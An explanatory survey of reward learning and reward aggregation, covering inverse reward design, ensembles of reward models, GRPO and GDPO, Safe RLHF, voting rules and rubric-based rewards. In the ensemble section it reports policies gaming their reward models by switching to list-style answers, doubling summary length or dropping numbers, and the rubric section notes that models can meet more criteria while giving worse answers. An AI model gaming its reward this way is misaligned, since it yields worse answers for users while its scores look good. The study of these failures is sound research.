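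In one demonstration, the robot could represent only its distance from the table, and a person kept correcting the angle of the cup. With a fixed β, the robot learned false weights and its path oscillated. It learned much less from those corrections when β was estimated, but still learned correctly from corrections to its distance from the table.

This test can miss a misspecified set. If Cleo's laptop is beside the short route on 70 of the 100 days, the best fit is the rug penalty with β = 0.66, which describes a slightly careless person who dislikes the rug. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for noise. They expect this to happen more often with richer reward spaces, where some candidate will explain almost any single correction. Only a large and varied set of corrections would then show that no candidate explains them all.

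### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Designers who write a reward by hand also leave things out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, and it never occurs to her that the robot might meet lava. Their method treats the reward she wrote as evidence about the one she intended. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind:

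P(stated reward, given intended weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃).

The vector φ̃ contains the feature totals the robot collects in the training environment when it follows the stated reward, so w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour under the intended reward. Applying Bayes' rule to the stated reward then gives a probability distribution over possible intended rewards.

Training contained no lava, so the total amount of lava encountered is zero whatever the robot does. Every possible weight for lava is therefore equally consistent with the stated reward, and the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start. Its behaviour then depends on how it combines the possible reward functions. Suppose it draws three from the distribution, with lava weights of −5, 0 and 5. A robot that maximises average reward will drive through lava as if it were harmless, because the average weight is 0. A robot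 that plans for the worst case uses −5 and goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning on grid maps in which 5% of the cells were lava. Worst-case planning kept the robot out of the lava far more reliably than following the stated reward literally. It worked even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings per cell, because rewards that implicitly penalized lava fitted the evidence as well as the stated one did. It worked less well when the stated reward depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the raw readings that matched behaviour based on those labels, and work out how uncertain that reward was.

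The robot's caution makes it avoid unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. The method also can't find a reward outside its reward space, so the intended reward must still lie near the linear span of the features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the true reward.

Two extensions have the same limit, because both search for the true reward within a space that somebody chose beforehand. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them into one distribution. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the robot question the designer.

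### When two sources conflict

Two sources of feedback may each strongly support a different reward. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness. At least one of the two inferred rewards must be wrong, but a robot learning from her can't tell which.

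Bayes' rule handles this badly. Suppose one source puts the value of cake at 0 and the other at 10, and the robot assumes that each is correct to within a standard deviation of 1. The combined estimate is 5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. This estimate is more certain than either source alone, even though a value of 5 is almost impossible according to each of them. The standard deviation would have been the same if the sources had agreed.

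Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to fall back on a broad distribution instead, and they list four properties it should have:

- It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- It should include the trade-offs between the two sources. If Alice asks for the fastest flight but usually books the cheapest, the robot should also consider flights in between.
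- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. In the strong version, this holds for each feature separately: if both sources would have a robot wash dishes with soap, it shouldn't have to ask about soap.
- Each source's preferred behaviour should come up about equally often, even if one source uses larger numbers.

Multitask inverse reward design (MIRD) combines the behaviour that two reward functions produce instead of averaging their weights. It picks a random fraction, say 30%, and simulates a set of runs in which 30% come from an agent that follows the first reward and 70% from an agent that follows the second. It then finds a single reward function that would lead an agent to the same average feature totals as the whole set. Repeating this with other fractions gives a distribution of rewards.

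Adding the two rewards can produce side effects that neither source would cause alone, which MIRD avoids. Suppose one source rewards cake and the other rewards toast. The robot can make one cake, one slice of toast, or 0.9 of each, but the third option leaves the kitchen dirty. Either source alone leads to a clean kitchen. Under the sum, the third option earns 1.8 and the others earn 1, so the robot chooses the third and leaves the kitchen dirty. Every reward in MIRD's distribution leads to feature totals between those of the two sources, so the kitchen stays clean. For the same reason, following any reward in the distribution is never worse for people than following the worse of the two sources.

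A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates agents that follow every feature-by-feature mixture of the two rewards. No method has all four properties:

| Method | Includes every mixture of weights | Includes every trade-off | Keeps behaviour the sources share | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | No | No | Only if all their behaviour matches | No |
| Bayes' rule with Gaussian errors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
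| All weighted averages of the rewards | No | No | Only if all their behaviour matches | Roughly |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if every mixture matches too | Yes |

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried the methods in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it cannot undo any step. A version of attainable utility preservation made the robot stop before an action that would rule out something it might later need to do.

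In the first test, one source assigned a value of 3 to cake, the other assigned 3 to toast, and both assigned 1 to pasta. If each source might be wrong about its highest-valued food, pasta could be the best choice, so the robot should leave the flour alone. It did so with MIRD-IF but made dough with MIRD. If one of the sources is right, however, the robot should make dough, and leaving the flour alone is too cautious. The right method therefore depends on how the sources are likely to be wrong, which the robot can't learn from the two rewards.

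In another test, both sources favoured cake, with values of 0.1 and 1. The robot made the cake under every method except Bayes' rule with Gaussian errors, which left a probability of about 22% that Alice disliked cake. When the sources favoured different foods and one used much larger numbers, MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to make the robot follow that source alone, though the robot sometimes did nothing. These results come from one tiny environment whose rules the robot knew completely. None of the methods helps if both sources leave out the same feature.

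### Asking people for the missing feature

Once a robot detects that its features can't explain a correction, it can ask the person to teach it a new feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot does this whenever its estimate of β falls below a threshold. Suppose someone pushes the arm away because it is carrying coffee over a laptop. The robot asks for a few "feature traces". For each one, the person places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

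The missing feature should have a higher value at each position on the trace than at any later position, so a trace of 20 positions provides 190 comparisons. A neural network uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn the feature from these comparisons. The robot then adds the feature to its reward with a weight of 0 and adjusts that weight using the push it could not explain.

In tests with a seven-jointed robot arm and in a simulated user study, this method produced rewards that worked better in new situations and needed less human input than rewards learned from full demonstrations. However, the network learning a feature picked up accidental correlations when it received both positions and orientations, so the researchers gave it only one or the other.

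A robot can sometimes do better without asking for features explicitly. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared this method with one that learns from demonstrations, corrections, and preferences together. The combined method did better when a feature was missing, even though the feature-learning robot first received ten traces for each missing feature. A simulated person gave all the feedback, so the comparison doesn't show which method is easier for real people.

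A feature can also be in the set but nearly absent from the feedback, perhaps because it is hard to demonstrate. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a robot that detects such features, names them in plain language and asks for demonstrations focused on them. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered the intended reward significantly better than random requests did. The robot can only name features it already has, so this method complements feature traces.

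### From objectives to weights

Designers can also try to prevent omissions before training starts. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a three-step procedure for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning.

The designer first lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters. For a self-driving car, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both save time, while driving smoothly keeps passengers comfortable. The designer then chooses a measure for each fundamental objective, such as trip time in seconds or a passenger's satisfaction rating.

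The second step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a graph of which measurements cause which others and gives each one a cost. A measurement is covered if it is selected or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose satisfaction depends only on trip time and jolting, and that measuring satisfaction costs 10, trip time 1 and jolting 2. Selecting trip time and jolting covers satisfaction for a total cost of 3. An algorithm for the maximum flow through a network finds the lowest-cost selection exactly.

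In the third step, people compare hypothetical trips, such as one that takes five minutes longer but costs $2 less than another, and the procedure uses their answers to fit a weight to each selected measurement. Each answer rules out part of the remaining range of weights. With only one trade-off, ten answers that each halve the range would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. With n measurements, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the initial range and ε is the acceptable error.

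Shi and Knox prove that the selection is optimal and derive the limit on questions from known results, but they report no experiment or user study, so it is unknown whether people who follow the procedure leave out less than other designers do. People can still omit something when they draw the graph. If passengers also care about the driver's choice of music and nobody draws that arrow, the procedure will treat satisfaction as covered and drop the one measurement that would have revealed the problem. The third step also treats every answer as final, so a mistaken answer can rule out the correct weights, and no later question can restore them.

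### Several reward models as a hedge

A reward model for a language model learns its own features, so developers have no list to inspect and often discover what is missing only after a policy exploits the omission. One precaution is to train several reward models on the same data and combine their scores, in the hope that if one scores a response too highly, the others won't.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example where averaging reward models works. An agent in a small grid world should stay in the inner of two rooms, and the simulated comparisons mostly cover that room. A single reward model sometimes gave high rewards by accident to places in the outer room, so new agents trained from scratch on that model could earn almost nothing under the true reward. Averaging five models reduced these accidental rewards because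 they appeared in different places in different models. Every new agent trained on the average did at least as well as the agent trained alongside the reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the idea on language models. They pretrained five versions of T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully, and summarising news articles without adding false claims.

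All 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on the Reddit and helpfulness tasks. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, so the researchers compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

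Comparisons determine only the differences between a model's scores, so the lowest or middle score of five models is meaningless unless the models share a zero point. The researchers therefore added a small training penalty that kept the sum of the two rewards in each pair close to zero.

On the Reddit task, the researchers used the largest reward models to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model then judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy:

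| Reward used to pick the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90% |

The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The median and the mean minus the standard deviation gave similar results, and taking the lowest score was generally worst. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on the Reddit task.

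Reinforcement learning moves the policy further from its starting point than picking the best output does, and the ensembles gave less protection under it. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining still did best, but the policies learned tricks that every member rewarded. On the helpfulness task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors easy to avoid.

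### Disagreement and shared mistakes

Suppose three reward models score one response 2, 2 and −4, and another 2, 2 and 2. The first response has a mean of 0 and a lowest score of −4, so any cautious rule for combining the scores will mark it down. The second gets 2 under every rule. If the second is a bad answer formatted as an attractive list, no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish it from a good answer that deserves a 2.

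Adding more reward models to the set doesn't remove the errors they share. If each model's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging K models leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/K of that variance. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of the variance, and averaging a thousand leaves about 50%.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared mistakes to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Members' scores tend to differ on close calls, so the spread in scores is a useful sign of uncertainty there. But training can push a policy towards outputs unlike any in the human data, where all the members may make the same error. The larger reward model used as the judge can make that error too, and it detected less reward hacking than a language model that had not seen the preference data.

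When the reward functions in a collection represent different people, as in the collections of Halpern and colleagues, a rule that penalizes disagreement would lower a response's score just because people disagree about it.

The T5 experiments are from 2023 and used small models, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. In later experiments with simulated robots, the ensembles of Metz and colleagues (2025) helped in some environments but not in others, and even the joint estimate in *MAVRL* (2026) remained vulnerable to faulty demonstrations.

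Shared mistakes are easier to find with evidence that doesn't come from the reward models. Counting lists showed the jump from 8% to 50% in list-style answers, while the ensemble's scores did not indicate a problem. Developers can also ask people to compare the policy's new outputs. These comparisons cover outputs on which the reward models had been extrapolating, so they can correct an error that all the members share.

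## How can one policy be trained on many reward functions?

Training one policy on many reward functions requires a rule for combining them, and different rules can lead to opposite behaviour from the same rewards. Developers can add the rewards up, set limits on some of them, rank them by importance, protect whoever is worst off, or hold a vote. Most of these rules assume that people's rewards share a scale.

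### Three responses and two people

Suppose Ana and Ben share a chatbot that has three possible responses to a question. Response A is worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben, B is worth 0 to Ana and 10 to Ben, and C is worth 4 to each.

| Aggregation rule | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Gives A if Ana has more weight and B if Ben has more |
| Highest minimum for each response | Gives C |
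| Highest minimum on average | Tosses a coin between A and B |

As with the robot's fast, clean and middle routes, no weighted sum selects C, and a coin toss between A and B gives each person 5 on average.

Whether the coin toss is fairer than C depends on how often the question comes up. If it comes up every day, Ana and Ben will both average close to 5 over a year. If they are choosing where to spend their only holiday, one of them will get 0, so C looks better. Averages can also hide a lasting imbalance, since a chatbot that always sides with Ana on health and with Ben on films may give them equal averages.

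### When adding rewards loses information

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how much more or less likely the response becomes.

When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before this step. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can erase differences between responses. Suppose two responses are each scored 0 or 1 for a correct answer and 0 or 1 for the right format. If one response totals 0 and the other totals 1, GRPO gives them signals of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response totals 2 instead, the signals are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger gap.

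Differences in scale between rewards cause a related problem. When *Two is better than one* (2026) combined two rewards before normalising them, the reward with much larger values dominated the training signal by a factor of about ten, which lowered the model's accuracy.

GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. In the example, the response that earns both rewards gets a signal of 1.41 instead of 0.71. A final step rescales the signals across the batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on calls to software tools and on AIME, a mathematics competition. On AIME, one reward was for correct answers and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens.

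| Task and model size | Measure | Add first (GRPO) | Normalise first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calls, 1.5 billion parameters | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, 1.5 billion parameters | Responses over the limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, 7 billion parameters | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
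| AIME, 7 billion parameters | Responses over the limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

On several other mathematics tests, the larger model did about equally well with either method.

Normalising each reward separately still weights the rewards implicitly. If 8 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets a signal of about 1 for correctness. If only one is correct, it gets nearly 4. A reward therefore counts for more when few responses earn it, whatever weight the developer chose. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that this implicit weighting lets conflicting rewards interfere with each other. In the extreme case, where three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, the two normalised signals cancel exactly if the rewards have equal weights. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present this as a case that GDPO handles.

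Lowering the weight on an easy reward also had little effect. In the AIME experiments, the models learned to stay within the length limit in about 100 steps, while their correctness fell. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the larger model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%. The share of responses over the limit was 12.3%, compared with 85.6% before training.

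### Limits with an adjustable penalty

A developer can maximise one reward while keeping another within a limit, instead of choosing weights. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to check each response against 14 categories of harm, then rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

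The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, R, and the safety judgments trained a cost model, C. A limit needs a zero point, which rankings don't supply. The harm labels do, because the cost model learns to give harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but this is hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

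maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where d sets a safety margin. During training, the algorithm maximises R − λC and keeps adjusting λ. If the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. Once the model is within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

Three rounds of this training cut the share of harmful responses on the test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. Dai and colleagues then tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100, and all gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. In principle, a fixed λ can do as well. If training also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, as RLHF usually does, the best policy within the limit also maximises R − λC for some fixed λ. But that value isn't known in advance, and trying only seven values can easily miss it.

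A limit on the average cost allows some very harmful responses, because nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 8. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and aims to provide one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

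### Strict priorities and merged models

Some objectives should never compensate for others. For example, brevity should never make up for a wrong answer. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) combines a primary and a secondary reward so that a response disfavoured by the primary reward can never rank above a favoured one because of the secondary reward. *CONCUR* (2026) applies a priority between rewards to every pair of responses in a group.

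Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, train specialist copies of a model on different rewards, then use them to teach a new copy, the student. Whenever the student writes a response, the algorithm checks the rewards in order of priority, and the specialist for the first failed check corrects the response. For example, the correctness specialist corrects a wrong answer even if the answer is also too long. The conciseness specialist teaches only when the answer is correct and well reasoned, and the algorithm leaves a response unchanged if it passes every check. The algorithm also removes any part of a correction that opposes a specialist with higher priority.

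Another method takes less compute and merges models that were each trained on a different reward. *Rewarded soups* (2023) takes a weighted average of their parameters. Developers can change the averaging weights later without training again, so each user could have a different mixture.

In the idealised case where averaging two models' parameters also averages their log-probabilities, the merged model is exactly the one that training on the average reward would produce. This follows from the formula Halpern and colleagues give for the best policy when training penalises distance from the starting model. In that formula, each response's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly it counts. For Ana and Ben, the average reward is 5 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so merging would still favour A and B. Real networks follow this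 pattern only roughly.

Jang and colleagues compared these methods on competition mathematics, using a 30-billion-parameter model. In the table, 0% is the starting model's score on each measure and 100% is the best specialist's score.

| Method | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, equal weights | −458% | −154% | 356% |
| GDPO, correctness weighted 25 times as much | −32% | −2% | 91% |
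| Other rewards only for correct answers | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| Merged specialists, weighted 2:1 towards correctness | 73% | 84% | 44% |
| Strict priorities | 103% | 103% | 47% |

With equal weights, the model learned to write much shorter responses, and its accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. The contrast is partly because GDPO rewarded short answers even when they were wrong, while the conciseness specialist was rewarded for short answers only when they were correct.

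Strict priorities' lead over merging is less certain than it looks in the table. The best specialist was only 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the starting model, so small differences in accuracy look large in the table. Each of the two accuracy figures also has a standard error of about 15 points on the table's scale. Strict priorities can also fail to improve the lowest-ranked objectives. In a test with five objectives, the student kept about 90% of the gains on the top two but was slightly worse than the starting model at checking its work and reasoning efficiently.

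### Protecting the worst-off group

When the reward functions belong to different people, a developer may want to help the people the policy serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first sorts people into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting each model to the people assigned to it. At each step of policy training, it then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

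They motivate this with what they call an impossibility result for single rewards. For two groups, the reward that one group loses under a policy trained on everyone's pooled feedback, compared with a policy trained for that group alone, is at least

constant × ε(1 − η),

where ε measures how much the groups' preferences differ and η is the group's share of the feedback. The minimum loss is therefore larger for small groups with unusual preferences. But no shared policy can give both Ana and Ben 10, however many reward functions it learns from. The theorem shows that sharing a policy has a cost, and that pooling the feedback puts more of it on minorities. It doesn't show that several rewards remove the cost.

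The experiments support the point about minorities. GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

The evidence that the worst-case method helps is weaker. Policies trained with it beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by one group's tastes and 60% by the other's. Training with a single reward learned from equal groups gave 56% and 52%. With only 50 test prompts, even the larger gap of eight points could easily be chance.

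The worst-case rule also depends on who is worst off, which we cannot tell from comparisons. If we add 20 to all of Ana's rewards, the Bradley-Terry model makes the same predictions, but Ben now has the lower reward under every response, so the rule always picks B. Such shifts do not change which response has the highest weighted sum. But weighted sums are biased toward people who choose more consistently, because the model fits larger reward differences to them, which gives them more influence on the total.

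### What voting theory adds

A vote uses only each person's ranking, so it avoids these problems but ignores how strongly people feel. For example, Ana ranks the responses A, C, B and Ben ranks them B, C, A, whether C is worth 1, 4 or 9 to them.

Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's preferences into a group decision. Its best-known result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951, is that with three or more options no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

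- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever people's rankings are.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person always decides the outcome.

Majority voting on each pair meets the last three conditions but can produce a circle, as it did for Ana, Ben and Cleo. Borda scores never produce a circle, but they break the third condition. In the earlier 60/40 example, adding C put A ahead of B, even though B was the majority's favourite. C could be just a clumsier version of A. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the winner can depend on how many versions of each answer the model writes.

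Developers often choose a voting rule without realising it. For example, when they fit one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices, they are using the Borda rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace the votes on each pair of responses with the majority's choice. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids Arrow's theorem by combining numerical rewards instead of rankings, using rules that satisfy six other axioms. This again requires comparing one person's rewards with another's.

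### Why people may misreport

People who know their feedback will shape a shared policy may gain by exaggerating it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. Suppose Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth. One response scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth.

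| What Ana reports | Total for the balanced response | Total for the brief response | Ana's real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares only about brevity | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| She also dislikes warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ana gains 0.25 by pretending to dislike warmth, and Ben loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that worst-case training can also be manipulated. With one method that maximises total reward, a single dishonest rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad.

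A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same person or only choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to show that, in the worst case, any strategyproof form of RLHF with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, or 10% with ten raters.

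One way around this limit is to take the median of people's weights on each feature. If five people give brevity weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1. If the last person reports 300 instead of 3, the median stays the same, but the mean jumps from 1 to 60.4. Because the method must estimate the weights from comparisons, raters still have a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each rater provides more data. The proof relies on the policy being able to adjust the average of each feature independently. That is doubtful for language models, since making an answer shorter often makes it less thorough.

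*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a more favourable case, in which raters can misreport only which response they prefer, not how strongly, and RLHF converges to a strategyproof voting rule. Park and colleagues instead attach costs to feedback, designed so that honest answers serve each rater best. All these results are theoretical and provide little evidence of how often real raters lie. To gain from lying, Ana also needs some idea of what Ben will report, which most paid annotators don't have.

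### A jury of reward models

Freedman built a system that learns a reward function for each person. A language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of these reward functions ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The vote takes place after the language model writes its responses, so developers can change the jury or the rule without retraining the model.

Freedman's preferred rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the jurors' next choices. Near-copies of an answer don't change the outcome, because when one copy is eliminated, its votes go to the other. However, the rule eliminates compromises early if they are nobody's first choice, so in a vote between Ana and Ben, C would be the first response eliminated.

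In the tests, simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Each juror gave different weights to six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority. The system estimated these weights from each juror's comparisons, and the estimated reward functions ranked 86% to 91% of pairs of answers correctly.

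When all 30 jurors came from the same century, the four voting rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality and marriage, instant-runoff and plurality voting most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Borda and Copeland most often chose the 20th-century jury's. The 16th-century jurors had similar rankings, which probably helped them under rules that depend on first-place votes.

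Freedman specified the values of each century by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how often the choice of rule would matter among real people. The jury can also choose only from the responses it receives, so no voting rule can select a compromise like C if the language model never writes one.

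## Do written criteria work as separate rewards for language models?

Training on written criteria usually produces better answers than training on one overall score from a judge. But when developers treat each criterion as a separate reward and add the rewards up, models can learn to meet more criteria while giving worse answers. A judge, usually another language model, checks each response against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. Each criterion is a small reward function, so rubric training is the largest practical trial of reward collections so far.

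### From rules to rubrics

In 2022, DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow partly using a model that estimated whether a response broke any of 23 written rules. A 2023 method called fine-grained RLHF used separate reward models for irrelevant text, factual errors and missing information. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces a parallel line of work from Constitutional AI (2022), in which written principles guide a language model's feedback, to Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned written rules directly into rewards for safety.

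Those systems mostly applied the same rules to every prompt. Current rubric training usually uses new criteria for each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formula:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k),

where c is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Since this weighted sum gives each response a single number, separate criteria can't express anything that one reward function couldn't. If they help, it must be because they make responses easier to judge or the reward easier to inspect and correct.

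People rarely write the criteria themselves. Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, based on reference answers. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a common mistake 0.9. In *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro wrote 352,938 criteria for 50,248 questions about images, or about seven each. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used instruction-following prompts with an average of 7.4 criteria each, curated by experts. In all three projects, a language model judged the responses during training.

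### Gains over a single score

Gunjal and colleagues compared several training signals on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained on 3,500 of the prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used to score responses | Test score |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
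| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by language models worked about as well as those written by people, but only when the model had a reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

These results are better evidence for writing criteria down than for rewarding each one separately. In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues also tried judging each criterion separately and adding up the verdicts, but the single score did better overall. They did not compare either method with a reward model trained on people's choices, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics work better than ordinary RLHF.

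GPT-4o-mini provided the training rewards and also graded the trained models, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. Multiple-choice science questions avoid this problem because they have known answers. On those questions, the best rubric method scored 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on GPT-4o-mini's overall rating.

Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which checking answers to closed problems and using rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than either alone. Tian and colleagues combined a reward for the correct final answer with rubric rewards, and cancelled both if a response made a listed mistake, such as describing something that wasn't in the image. This worked better than training with the answer reward alone.

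### Do more criteria keep helping?

Many criteria have no effect at a given moment in training. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so when rewards are added up, a criterion that every response meets, or every response misses, cancels out. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that between 52% and 81% of criteria had the same verdict for every response in a group, depending on the dataset and model.

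Checking fewer criteria can still make training less effective. Training with all the criteria raised the average share of criteria the model met by only 2.4 percentage points. When the judge checked a random half of the criteria instead, the model lost 2.3 points of that gain. When Yazdani and colleagues chose the half that best distinguished the current responses, and combined the verdicts with their own method, the result was within 0.1 points of standard training with all the criteria.

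An extra criterion therefore seems to help if it gives different scores to the responses that the model actually writes. A longer rubric is more likely to contain such criteria, but it also gives the model more chances to earn points without writing better responses.

### How adding up criteria can reward the worse answer

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their baby has a fever. A rubric gives 5 points for saying clearly when to seek urgent care and 1 point for each of ten minor items, such as a reminder to offer fluids. One response includes all ten minor items but omits the urgent-care advice. Another gives the advice and three of the minor items.

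| Response | Criteria added up separately | Advice grouped with three minor items |
|---|---|---|
| All ten minor items, no urgent-care advice | 10/15 | 7/15 |
| Urgent-care advice and three minor items | 8/15 | 8/15 |

In the last column, the advice and those three minor items form one group worth 8 points. A response earns them only if it meets all four criteria, so the response without the advice gets nothing for the three items.

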